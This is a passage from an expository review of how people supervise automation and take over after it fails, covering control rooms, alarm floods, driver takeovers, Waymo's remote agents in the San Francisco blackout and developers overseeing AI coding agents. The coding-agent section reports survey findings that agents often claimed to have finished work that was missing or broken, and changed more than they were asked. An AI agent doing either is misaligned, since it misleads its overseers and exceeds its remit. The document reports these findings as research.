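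Another weakness is that the experiment had only eight crews. With that many crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences between conditions. It could easily miss a smaller effect that would still matter in a real control room. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare how much automation helped in normal operation with how much it hindered crews after a failure.

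Endsley (2024) similarly argued in her reply that methodological limitations and conceptual errors left Skraaning and Jamieson's criticism of the lumberjack effect unsupported.

### What counts as a failure, and which people to study

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have never settled which failures are suitable for testing predictions about people. They use three aviation safety events to challenge a definition they consider too narrow, in which automation fails only when the aid itself stops or gives a wrong answer. In a real aircraft or plant, a faulty sensor can also feed bad data to a computer that is working as designed. Operators have to keep the process safe before they can find out which part is at fault.

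This is a fair description of the operator's problem, but it does not make the nuclear experiment a good test of the lumberjack effect. The model predicts what happens when people lose help they have come to depend on. If researchers counted every broken valve as an automation failure, they would be testing a different prediction, and a negative result would be weak evidence against the original one.

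The two sides also disagree about how far results from simple experiments apply to complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning believe that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from their parts. They would therefore build design principles from observations of complex work instead of deducing them from laboratory results. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked data from real operators in complex settings, and call the model's application there an open issue. But they expect further experiments of the same general type to settle it.

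There is reasonable evidence that people with little experience do worse when they lose a machine that has been choosing for them, but it is still uncertain whether trained crews do. Expertise might protect them, because an operator who knows the plant well can work out what it is doing faster. That protection might weaken over the years, if Bainbridge was right that knowledge fades without use.

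A more decisive experiment would give expert crews a procedure system that itself skips a step or shuts down, and would vary how much the system had been doing until then. It would need far more than eight crews and a statistical method that can distinguish good evidence of no difference from a lack of evidence. Until someone runs such an experiment, the meta-analysis suggests a precaution for designers: if people may have to take over, it is probably worth leaving them some part in choosing and carrying out actions, even though routine performance may suffer. Onnasch and colleagues found no medium degree of automation that brought the benefits without the risk.

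### Showing people what changed

Display designers can also try to help people catch up. Van der Kleij and colleagues tested an aid for operators of dynamic positioning systems, which use a vessel's thrusters to hold it in place at sea. These operators have little to do while the system works, but may have very little time to act if a drilling platform drifts towards another. Two experienced operators told the researchers that they look for early signs of trouble in changing values, such as the power going to a thruster.

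Twenty-two students monitored nine values on a simulated vessel. None of them had operated such a system before. In half of the scenarios, they had to leave the display for about two minutes to do a demanding attention task. A loud alarm then called them back, and they chose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel. In some scenarios, an aid placed an arrow beside any value that had risen or fallen markedly within five seconds. The arrow stayed, so a student who had been away could see that the value had changed.

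| Condition | Correct decisions | Average time to a correct decision | Mental effort (scale of 0 to 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s | 50 |
| No interruption, arrows | 70% | 14.8 s | 53 |
| Interruption, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s | 79 |
| Interruption, arrows | 78% | 23.9 s | 67 |

With the arrows, interrupted people were almost as accurate as people who had watched throughout, but they still took about nine seconds longer than uninterrupted people without arrows. They were 2.5 seconds faster than interrupted people without arrows, though this difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

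Van der Kleij and colleagues explain the remaining delay with a framework by St. John and Smallman, in which people first recall what they were doing and then look for changes. The arrows helped only with the second step. This fits the memory-for-goals model, since an arrow beside a thruster reading does not remind the operator of the plan to check the wind next. A note of the operator's last action or current goal might serve as that reminder, but the experiment did not test one.

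The students rated their own situation awareness higher with the arrows after an interruption, but they gave these ratings after the scenario was over. The arrows had no clear benefit when participants could watch without a break. Accuracy was lower with the arrows, though the difference was not statistically significant, and participants complained that the arrows were distracting and gave them more to attend to. The researchers say the arrows raised workload in this condition, but the difference was only about three points on a 150-point scale, and they reported no test of it.

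A sensible compromise would be to show the changes only when someone returns to the display. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest using eye movements to detect when a person is trying to catch up. A button that replays or marks all changes from the last few minutes would be simpler, but it would help only people who realise they have missed something.

### Questions that keep a supervisor involved

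An aid can also try to stop people from losing track in the first place. A weakness of frozen-screen questions is that people start to watch for the answers. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) at Delft University of Technology used this effect as an aid, putting questions about the traffic next to the radar screen while the automation was running.

Eight staff members and students, who knew the simulator but were not professional controllers, supervised a fully automated sector with about 12 aircraft at a time. Roughly every 100 seconds, they were asked a yes-or-no question and had 30 seconds to answer. In some runs, the questions were about what was on the screen and what it meant, such as whether a particular aircraft was a heavy one. In others, they were about what the information on the screen meant and what would happen next, such as how long before two aircraft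 came dangerously close. The automation failed after 7 or 29 minutes. An alarm sounded, the questions stopped, and the participants had to direct the aircraft themselves.

Workload jumped after the failure, as expected, but less so after the questions about the future, particularly when the automation had been running for 29 minutes. This is plausible, because someone who has just worked out which aircraft will conflict has already done part of a takeover.

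However, the participants did not control the traffic noticeably better. Nobody let two aircraft come closer than permitted in any condition. The type of question did not significantly affect how many instructions they gave or how long the collision warning was active. Kim and colleagues point out that answering questions gave people no practice in directing aircraft. The task may also have been too easy to reveal a difference in safety, and eight people are too few to rule one out.

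The experiment had no condition without questions, so its results can suggest that questions about the future are better than simpler ones, but not that either kind is better than no questions. Some of the harder questions were unclear, and participants guessed the answers. They also found the questions annoying, especially after an early failure, probably because it was hard to answer them while watching the traffic. Kim and colleagues concluded that the tool might not suit live operations and would be more promising for training. That seems right, since distracting a trainee does not put real aircraft at risk.

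### When too many alarms sound at once

Alarms are supposed to help operators find a problem, but in a large plant one fault can trigger many of them. If a pump stops, the flow from it falls, then the level in a tank, then perhaps the pressure in the next vessel, and each may have its own alarm. The operator has to find the cause in a growing list of consequences. Operators at Three Mile Island and the crew of Qantas Flight 32 both faced this kind of alarm flood.

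The usual limits on alarm rates come from two documents. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body based in Britain, and ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. Under EEMUA 191, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable in steady operation. One every five minutes is manageable, one every two minutes is probably too demanding, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable.

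EEMUA 191 rates up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable, 20 to 100 as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as excessive. ISA-18.2 similarly gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood, and its target is for floods to take up less than about 1% of the time.

The separate limit for upsets matters because an average can hide them. A plant with no alarms for 23 hours and 144 in the next hour would meet the average of one every ten minutes, but its operator would then have only 25 seconds for each alarm. After an interruption, the students in the positioning experiment took about that long to choose a response to a single alarm, and they didn't have to carry it out. They were beginners, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the limits are not too cautious.

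The limits come mainly from industrial experience and surveys, including research by Bransby and Jenkinson for Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 1998, not from experiments that found a sudden drop in performance at those points. Counting alarms also doesn't measure how difficult they are to handle. Ten alarms with one obvious cause may be easier than three that seem to contradict each other.

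Many plants have far exceeded the limits. The table gives approximate figures from an industry comparison that alarm engineers have often reproduced.

| | Average alarms a day | Peak alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191 guidance | 144 | 10 |
| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 180 |
| Power generation | 2,000 | 350 |

By these figures, the average rates were roughly 8 to 14 times the recommended maximum, and the peaks 18 to 35 times. The data are more than 15 years old, and plants that measure their alarms may do so because they already have a problem, so the figures probably don't represent all of industry today. But they show that some operators had far too many alarms even on ordinary days. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms. Split evenly, that left each operator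 less than five seconds per alarm.

ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a condition that requires a timely response, so engineers can start by removing any alarm that requires none. They can also group alarms with a common cause, or suppress the ones expected after a pump stops. But a second, unrelated fault may trigger a suppressed alarm, so engineers need to test the suppression rules with combinations of faults, and operators need a quick way to see what the system has suppressed.

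## Records from vehicles in use: short warnings and simultaneous requests for help

Liang and colleagues report that 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers took an average of 1.14 seconds, with the manufacturers' own means ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. If each manufacturer counted equally, the average would be at least 1.40 seconds, so most of the cases must have come from manufacturers with fast drivers. The slowest manufacturer can have supplied at most about one case in seven.

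### Why test drivers look fast

California requires every company that tests automated cars on its public roads to report disengagements, the moments when the automation stops driving and a person takes over. Dixit, Chand and Nair used data from these trials in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), an early analysis of reaction times. But only early versions of the annual report required companies to give drivers' reaction times, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). Much of the public data on reaction times therefore comes from early prototypes.

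Test drivers watch the road because their job is to be ready when the car fails. They have no other activity to set aside, and they probably know which junctions cause trouble. An owner whose car has driven itself without a fault for six months is much less prepared. The records therefore show roughly how fast a prepared driver can take over, but they provide little evidence of how fast an ordinary user will do so.

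Reaction times don't show what happened after the driver's first response, including near misses. There is also no reaction time when nobody notices a failure, or when a good driver sees trouble coming and takes over before any signal.

### Half a second of warning

Even so, the records are useful as a lower bound on the time people need to take over. If prepared drivers need about a second, a much shorter warning will be too short for most people. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, found such warnings in two Level 2 cars.

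The researchers modelled their tests on two crashes in China in 2022 in which the cars gave no warning. In one, a car left a motorway at 111 km/h without slowing for the curved exit. Its steering assistance switched off 2.4 seconds before the crash, and the driver began to brake and steer only in the last 0.75 seconds. In the other, a car ran into an engineering vehicle at a construction site.

On a closed track, Li and colleagues had both cars drive into bends at 60 to 120 km/h, with an experienced driver on board. The cars left their lane in four of the twelve combinations of car, bend and speed.

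| Radius of bend | Speed | Car | Time from warning to leaving the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 90 km/h | A | 0.79 s |
| 250 m | 120 km/h | A | 0.42 s |
| 250 m | 120 km/h | B | 0.47 s |
| 500 m | 120 km/h | A | 0.48 s |

In the second row, Car A was 19 centimetres from the line when the warning came, so it was drifting sideways at about 45 centimetres a second. At that rate, the car would be a third of a metre over the line if the driver responded in 1.14 seconds, and a full metre over if the driver took 2.72 seconds, the average in the experiments. The real drift might be worse, because the lane-keeping function switched off as soon as the warning sounded. On the wider bend at 110 km/h, the same car came within 8 centimetres of the line with no warning.

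Li and colleagues treated lane-departure warnings as takeover requests because neither car ever issued an actual request. A manufacturer could fairly object that the two are different, and that a Level 2 driver should already be watching. But relying on the driver to watch makes safety depend on constant attention, which people find very hard to sustain when little happens.

At 60 km/h, neither test car recognised an overturned car, a traffic cone or a cardboard box, and car B also missed an ordinary stationary car. In the nine tests where a car failed to recognise the obstacle, the driver took control an average of 1.40 seconds before a collision would have happened. This figure partly reflects the drivers' instructions, which were to step in once a collision was two seconds away or less.

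Li and colleagues recommend at least 4.12 seconds for takeovers that require braking and 1.87 seconds for those that require steering. They calculated the first figure by adding the 1.40 seconds to the 2.72-second average from earlier research, and the second by adding it to the 0.47-second warning that car B happened to give. This method would give a shorter minimum for a car that warned its driver even later, so 1.87 seconds should not guide design. The tests support the narrower conclusion that a warning half a second before the car leaves its lane is too late to rely on, even for the alert drivers who took part.

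### When the person is not in the car

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, but its software can send a request to a person in an operations centre when it can't resolve a situation. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works, and his office published their replies.

Motional, one of the seven, describes a simple case in which the car stops safely at a confusing pick-up point and sends the operations centre a description of the scene with a proposed plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The software carries out the manoeuvre only after checking that it is safe at that moment. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a similar system. Its agents do not follow any car between requests. Each request goes to a free agent with the right certification, who gives advice and returns to a common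 pool.

This is a much smaller task than taking the wheel, since the software keeps driving. Tesla is an exception because it lets its agents steer a car directly, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort.

The agent still has to understand the scene, however, and starts with no knowledge of the trip. For example, a car may stop at a traffic light that appears to be out and need someone to confirm that it may cross. The agent has to judge from the camera pictures and the map whether the light is out or just hidden by glare. A police officer may be waving traffic through, a pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb, and a driver on the left may have arrived first. The agent cannot feel the car move and may not hear a siren. The pictures also arrive slightly late. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad.

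Waymo's letter gives the average time from request to advice as "a matter of seconds". People in the animated-traffic experiment needed 7 to 12 seconds to work out where the surrounding cars were, so an agent who answers faster than that is probably answering a narrow question without a full picture of the scene. This is reasonable if the software handles everything else, but the answer to a narrow question can depend on something the agent overlooks. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Markey's office, cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information. The software did not catch the mistake, although all seven companies had assured the senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice.

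One case doesn't show how often agents misread a scene. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, but its letter contains no scores. Studies of how well remote agents understand what they see would be more useful here than further studies of network delay, since an agent can receive an up-to-date image and still misunderstand it.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents work in the Philippines. There is roughly one agent on duty for every 43 cars, though some of the cars will be parked or charging. This staffing level is enough only while few cars need help at the same moment.

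### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

But the software sometimes sent its choice to an agent for confirmation first. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early on, when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road until agents responded.

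Fortune describes cars that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of junctions. One resident found five crowded around the traffic light outside his home. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis were stuck for two minutes or more, while The Voice of San Francisco describes almost 1,600 stoppages. A count of stoppages seems more likely than a count of cars, because Fortune put Waymo's fleet in the city at hundreds of cars, and the same car could have stopped several times.

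The stoppages soon affected the emergency services. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars directly hindered them. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a city supervisor who described fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars.

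Emergency crews could call a Waymo hotline to have a car moved, but the same surge delayed answers on the hotline. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and that one spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor asked Waymo's chief executive to take the company's cars off the streets. Waymo suspended the service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It resumed the service on Sunday afternoon. SFCTA counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. Waymo gave KQED a slightly different count of 62 retrievals by its own crews or tow trucks and two cases in which emergency workers moved a car.

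### Waymo's account and its critics

In January, Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled or give a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a hearing on 2 March, city supervisors questioned the company's representatives, who apologised. One representative, Sam Cooper, agreed that Waymo "did not perform well".

Cooper also said that Waymo had updated its software so that cars receive information about regional power cuts and cross dark junctions more decisively. It had trained its hotline staff further, set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first, and improved its staffing for large incidents. But the representatives would not say how many people Waymo had added, how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have enough capacity. They also would not commit to linking the cars' software to the city's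 warnings to avoid an area.

One supervisor doubted that agents in the Philippines could assess an emergency in San Francisco. Waymo replied that the agents' location had made no difference in the blackout. That is plausible, since an extra tenth of a second of network delay cannot explain a wait of several minutes. Waymo also had reason to call the event extraordinary, because the power cut would have caused traffic jams even without robotaxis and the city had told residents to stay at home.

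Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software had apparently not failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and he thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo's account supports his main point, since the company also reported more requests than its staff could answer in time.

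In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered several possible explanations before Waymo had published its own. One was that companies sort and assign requests badly, which makes delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If agents take requests strictly in the order they arrive, they may spend their time on a car that cannot move until someone frees the car in front. Smith made clear that he was speculating, but Waymo's later decision to put urgent problems first suggests that its old method needed improvement.

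### How a queue grows while everyone works at full speed

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 40 agents are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 80 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, an average of 60 requests arrive each minute. If the cars' problems are unrelated, the number in a given minute typically varies by about 8 (the square root of 60), so it exceeds 80 in fewer than one minute in a hundred, and any queue soon clears.

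A power cut gives many cars the same problem at once. Suppose that requests now arrive at 120 a minute. The queue grows by 40 a minute, and after half an hour:

$$\text{requests waiting} = (120 - 80) \times 30 = 1{,}200$$

$$\text{wait for the newest request} = \frac{1{,}200}{80} = 15\ \text{minutes}$$

Every agent would still be answering in 30 seconds, so a manager who looked only at handling times would not notice that a car at the back of the queue was blocking its lane for a quarter of an hour.

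| Change | Requests handled per minute | Waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1,200 | 15 min |
| Agents answer in 27 s instead of 30 s | 89 | 933 | 10.5 min |
| Ten more agents | 100 | 600 | 6 min |
| The software sends half as many requests | 80 | 0 | None |
| The power cut affects twice as many cars | 80 | 4,800 | 60 min |

Answering faster helps only up to a point, because requests increase with the number of cars affected and there is a limit to how quickly a person can understand a street scene. Agents who answered each request in 15 seconds could keep up with 120 requests a minute, but they would probably look at each junction less carefully, and a surge twice as large would still overwhelm them.

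The calculation does not account for the limited number of cars that can send requests, or for Waymo's cars resolving most of their questions before an agent answers. Both would shorten the queue. The calculation also leaves out cars that need help only because a stalled robotaxi is in their way, which would lengthen it.

Operators in a control room face much the same problem in an alarm flood. The usual backups give limited protection against failures with a common cause. Waymo has four operations centres, so three can carry on if one fails, but a surge of requests from the streets reaches all four. The hotline had the same weakness and slowed down just when the emergency services needed it to get around the backlog.

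### Fewer requests, more staff or an earlier stop

Waymo's main remedy, software that requests fewer confirmations, addresses the cause most directly, but it also removes a check that the company once considered necessary. That matters little if agents nearly always confirmed the car's choice. If they sometimes stopped a car from crossing in front of a fire engine, the company needs another way to prevent that. Waymo should know from its logs how often agents disagreed with the software, but it has not published the figure.

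Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Reuters, carried by Insurance Journal) that the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would help if they could start within minutes, before the queue grew very long, but keeping them idle for most of the year would be expensive.

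Stopping the requests early may be cheaper. In the example, 400 requests would be waiting after ten minutes. If no new ones arrived after that, the 40 agents would clear them in five minutes. So Koopman's advice to suspend the service at once makes sense, provided the cars can park without help. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. The company did not say in the letter how well this works in a sudden surge.

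Some of the rules under discussion would not have prevented the backlog. The Office of Senator Markey has announced a bill with standards for network delay, the location and qualifications of agents, and reporting. Limits on network delay make sense for a company whose agents steer cars remotely, but the cars in San Francisco were waiting for an agent to become free. A California law is more relevant because it covers how quickly a person answers. It gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. A company that meets this rule on ordinary days could still fail in a blackout if the same people also have to answer the cars.

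Cummings and Koopman would also require further permits once a fleet grows beyond a certain size, so that the company has to show it can handle a large-scale failure. A regulator could test this with a drill in which a large share of the fleet requests help at once. To set a realistic number of requests, the regulator would need to know how often the cars request help on a normal day, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their agents intervene.

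## Surveys and usage logs: the strain of supervising AI agents

Unlike a driver or a remote operator, a developer who takes a task back from an AI agent usually doesn't have to act immediately. If the agent stops halfway through a change to a payment system, the files stay as they are. The hard part is finding out what the agent did and whether any of it is right.

### Stopping, reading and undoing

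Suppose an agent has spent forty minutes changing how an online shop calculates tax, and the developer notices it editing the code for refunds. The developer stops it and compares the old and new versions of perhaps a dozen files. Some of the agent's actions, such as a command that changed a database, may have left no trace in the code, and some may depend on an assumption from an earlier session. The developer can correct the agent and let it continue, finish the work by hand, or undo the agent's changes. Version control keeps earlier copies of the files, so the developer can easily undo edits to them, but it can't restore a deleted database.

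Developers seem to correct agents and delete their code far more often than they repair it by hand. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to log their work with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is one instruction and the agent's response). In another 45.7%, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. About 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in the project. People deleted about 30% and agents rewrote 8%, which leaves only about 3% that people rewrote directly.

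These developers were early adopters, and the figures are still changing. An earlier analysis of 6,000 sessions by the same team found that only 44% of agents' code survived, according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). That paper also cites Tang and colleagues, who found that developers often rely on agents to understand and check code as well as write it. A developer who does this is poorly prepared to take over when the agent gets stuck.

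Many interventions are brief. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found a median of two rounds where people stepped in, although some developers went through four to nine. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), agents translated six programs from C to Rust. The agents asked for help 125 times, and a software filter resolved 96 of the requests. The user answered the other 29 in about five minutes each, without editing any code. Answering all 125 at that pace would have taken more than ten hours instead of about two and a half. Neither figure includes the time the user spent following the work between requests.

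### Less work, but demanding work

Logs record what developers did, but not how tiring it was. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, recruited through LinkedIn posts, referrals and Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Half of the respondents used agents daily, and 91% used at least two agents.

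The team received 583 responses and rejected almost two-thirds of them. They removed 122 for reasons such as duplicate answers or failed attention checks, 251 because people had finished implausibly fast, and seven because the answers looked suspicious when read. One of the seven contained the phrase "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a chatbot had written it. Strict screening makes sense when software can fill in questionnaires, though it may have excluded some people who answered quickly. The main results pointed in the same direction in both groups of recruits. But the survey left out developers who had given up on agents, who may have found supervision hardest.

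Most respondents agreed that agents reduced their workload (83%) and the mental effort of their tasks (72%). Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The activity most often rated this way was making sense of code they had not written (59%), followed by keeping track of what had changed across files, sessions or agents (58%) and not knowing whether the output was right and complete (57%).

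Half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and at least five highly demanding activities. Both can be true because someone who used to write code for six hours and now checks it for two may do less work but find each minute harder. However, developers also struggle to understand changes made by colleagues, and the survey did not ask them to compare those with changes made by agents, so it cannot show how much of the strain is specific to agents.

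The developers mostly stepped in because of how the agent handled the task: it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. According to 41% of respondents, agents also often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

Wu and colleagues then compared these demands and problems with how developers felt about their work. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to agree that agents had reduced their job satisfaction (a rank correlation of 0.34) and that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working (0.37). Both correlations are moderate. The team tested 198 pairs of answers and found statistically significant correlations in 90 of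 them after correcting for the number of tests.

Because the survey took place at one point in time, the links do not show that supervision causes self-doubt. People who already doubt themselves may check more anxiously and find checking more tiring, and a heavy workload or an impatient manager could cause both the self-doubt and the fatigue. Researchers could learn more by following the same developers for several months, or by randomly limiting how many agents each supervises.

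Strain may also weaken developers' checks on agents' code. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement was somewhat more common among developers who found approval requests and other interruptions demanding. The cause is uncertain, but 69% agreed that line-by-line reading could not keep up with the amount of code agents produced.

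### Approving more and interrupting more

Coding agents can ask for permission before each action, or the user can let them act without asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined this choice in millions of interactions, many of them with its own coding agent, Claude Code. It found that users with about 10 sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. New users let the agent act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article on the study.

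Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that the rise in interruptions is small. Both readings are reasonable, since the rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run to the end.

The rate per turn is also hard to interpret. If experienced users assign longer tasks, each turn contains more actions, so they could interrupt more turns while checking each action less. People who stayed for 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start. The logs record when someone pressed stop, but not whether they had spotted a real mistake or how many mistakes they missed.

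The survey suggests that the change may not always be deliberate. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action, such as accessing the internet or running a destructive command, without looking closely. Careful code reviewers did this almost as often as everyone else (61% against 67%). Developers who gave agents more freedom did not use more safeguards. Approving a familiar, harmless command without reading it is reasonable, but a person who does so all day may also approve a harmful one. Only 20% of respondents kept or audited a log of agents' actions, so many would have trouble working out later what an agent had done.

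### Cognitive debt

Researchers call the loss of working understanding cognitive debt. The name comes from technical debt, the future work programmers create when they take shortcuts in code. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, define it as the accumulated gap between what a person or team understands about the software and what they need to understand to work on it. It differs from skill decay because an excellent programmer can know nothing about a particular program. Storey, in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), treats it as a property of teams. No one has to understand the whole system, but someone has to understand each part well enough to change it safely.

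Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly blog posts, articles and online discussions by practitioners. They found that the debt can build up unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests, until someone has to change or explain it. The practitioners described harder debugging, slower work and knowledge scattered across the team. The review shows what worries developers, but the researchers did not try to estimate how common these problems are.

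Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested something close to a takeover. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to add features without the agent.

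The agent users had finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less well. When they lost the agent, they extended the code about as successfully as the chatbot users. Balepur and colleagues think this is because the agent left better code to build on but its users understood less of it, and the two effects cancelled out. Among students whose first version was equally good, the chatbot users extended it more successfully. But these chatbot users may have been stronger programmers in ways the background quiz missed, since they had done equally well without an agent.

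Students who reviewed and accepted the agent's changes file by file scored higher on the questions than those who accepted changes automatically, but lower than the average chatbot user. Only seven students reviewed changes this way, and they tended to know more about web programming beforehand.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 participants each wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a third that the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find them.

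| Code | Average time to write it | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 14 min 31 s | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People understood code from the chatbot less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. The chatbot saved ten minutes of writing but added half a minute of searching and led to some missed errors. That seems worthwhile for a short program that nobody will open again. It could stop being worthwhile in a large system, where people return to the code many times and a missed error can do real damage. Oertel and colleagues could not measure this because they tested single functions within one sitting.

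Not every experiment finds a difference in understanding between working with and without AI. Oertel and colleagues cite one by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 people showed no major difference, although those who let the AI direct the work struggled when they had to work without it. How people use AI may therefore matter as much as whether they use it.

Designers can also try to build interfaces that keep the developer's understanding up to date. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave eight developers a live map of the project that marked what the agent had changed, while eight others had only a chat window. The two groups had similar main comprehension scores. Developers with the map showed a better grasp of how the parts related, but reported higher mental demand. With so few people, the differences could be due to chance, though following an agent's work plausibly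 takes effort.

### What written notes can save

An agent may be able to write down some of the understanding that its supervisor never formed. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much such notes help when another AI agent takes over the work. They interrupted an agent while it was repairing software, for example just after its first test result, and froze the files. A new agent then took over with the files alone, with the full log of earlier work, or with one of two kinds of notes. They repeated this at 181 points in 75 tasks, with three AI models as successors.

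The table gives the results for Qwen, which had also started the tasks. A step is one action by the agent or one result it received. The starting text is the median amount of text the new agent had to read before acting.

| What the new agent received | Starting text (characters) | Median steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 7,200 | 99 | 46.4% |
| Files and full log | 87,000 | 41 | 52.5% |
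| Files and a free-form summary | 9,800 | 53 | 51.4% |
| Files and structured notes | 10,000 | 55 | 50.8% |

Across the three models, the extra context cut the median number of steps by 20 to 59% and the amount of text the models processed by 42 to 63%. It helped less with solving the task, and for two of the three models the gains from notes were not statistically significant. Agents that took over with only the files needed the most steps when the first agent had already seen a test fail and tried a fix, because the files did not show what it had tried.

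These percentages cannot be applied to people. The agents did best with the full log, but a person reading 250 words a minute, at six characters a word, would need nearly an hour to read the extra 80,000 characters. The notes would take about two minutes. Notes that list the changed files, the last test and any remaining doubts are therefore probably much more useful than a log to a person taking over, even if they omit something.

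Notes could also explain decisions that the developer never made, which a reminder cannot do. But the agent writes much of the notes and may wrongly record a task as finished. KC and Budathoki told the successors to treat the notes as evidence and check them against the files, which is good advice for people too. Repeating the experiment with human developers would show how much of the saving remains after they check the notes.

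### Overseeing several tools at once

Most of this evidence concerns programmers, but *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) covers office work more widely, with a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. The researchers, from the Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, define "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Respondents described mental fog, headaches, a buzzing feeling and slower decisions.

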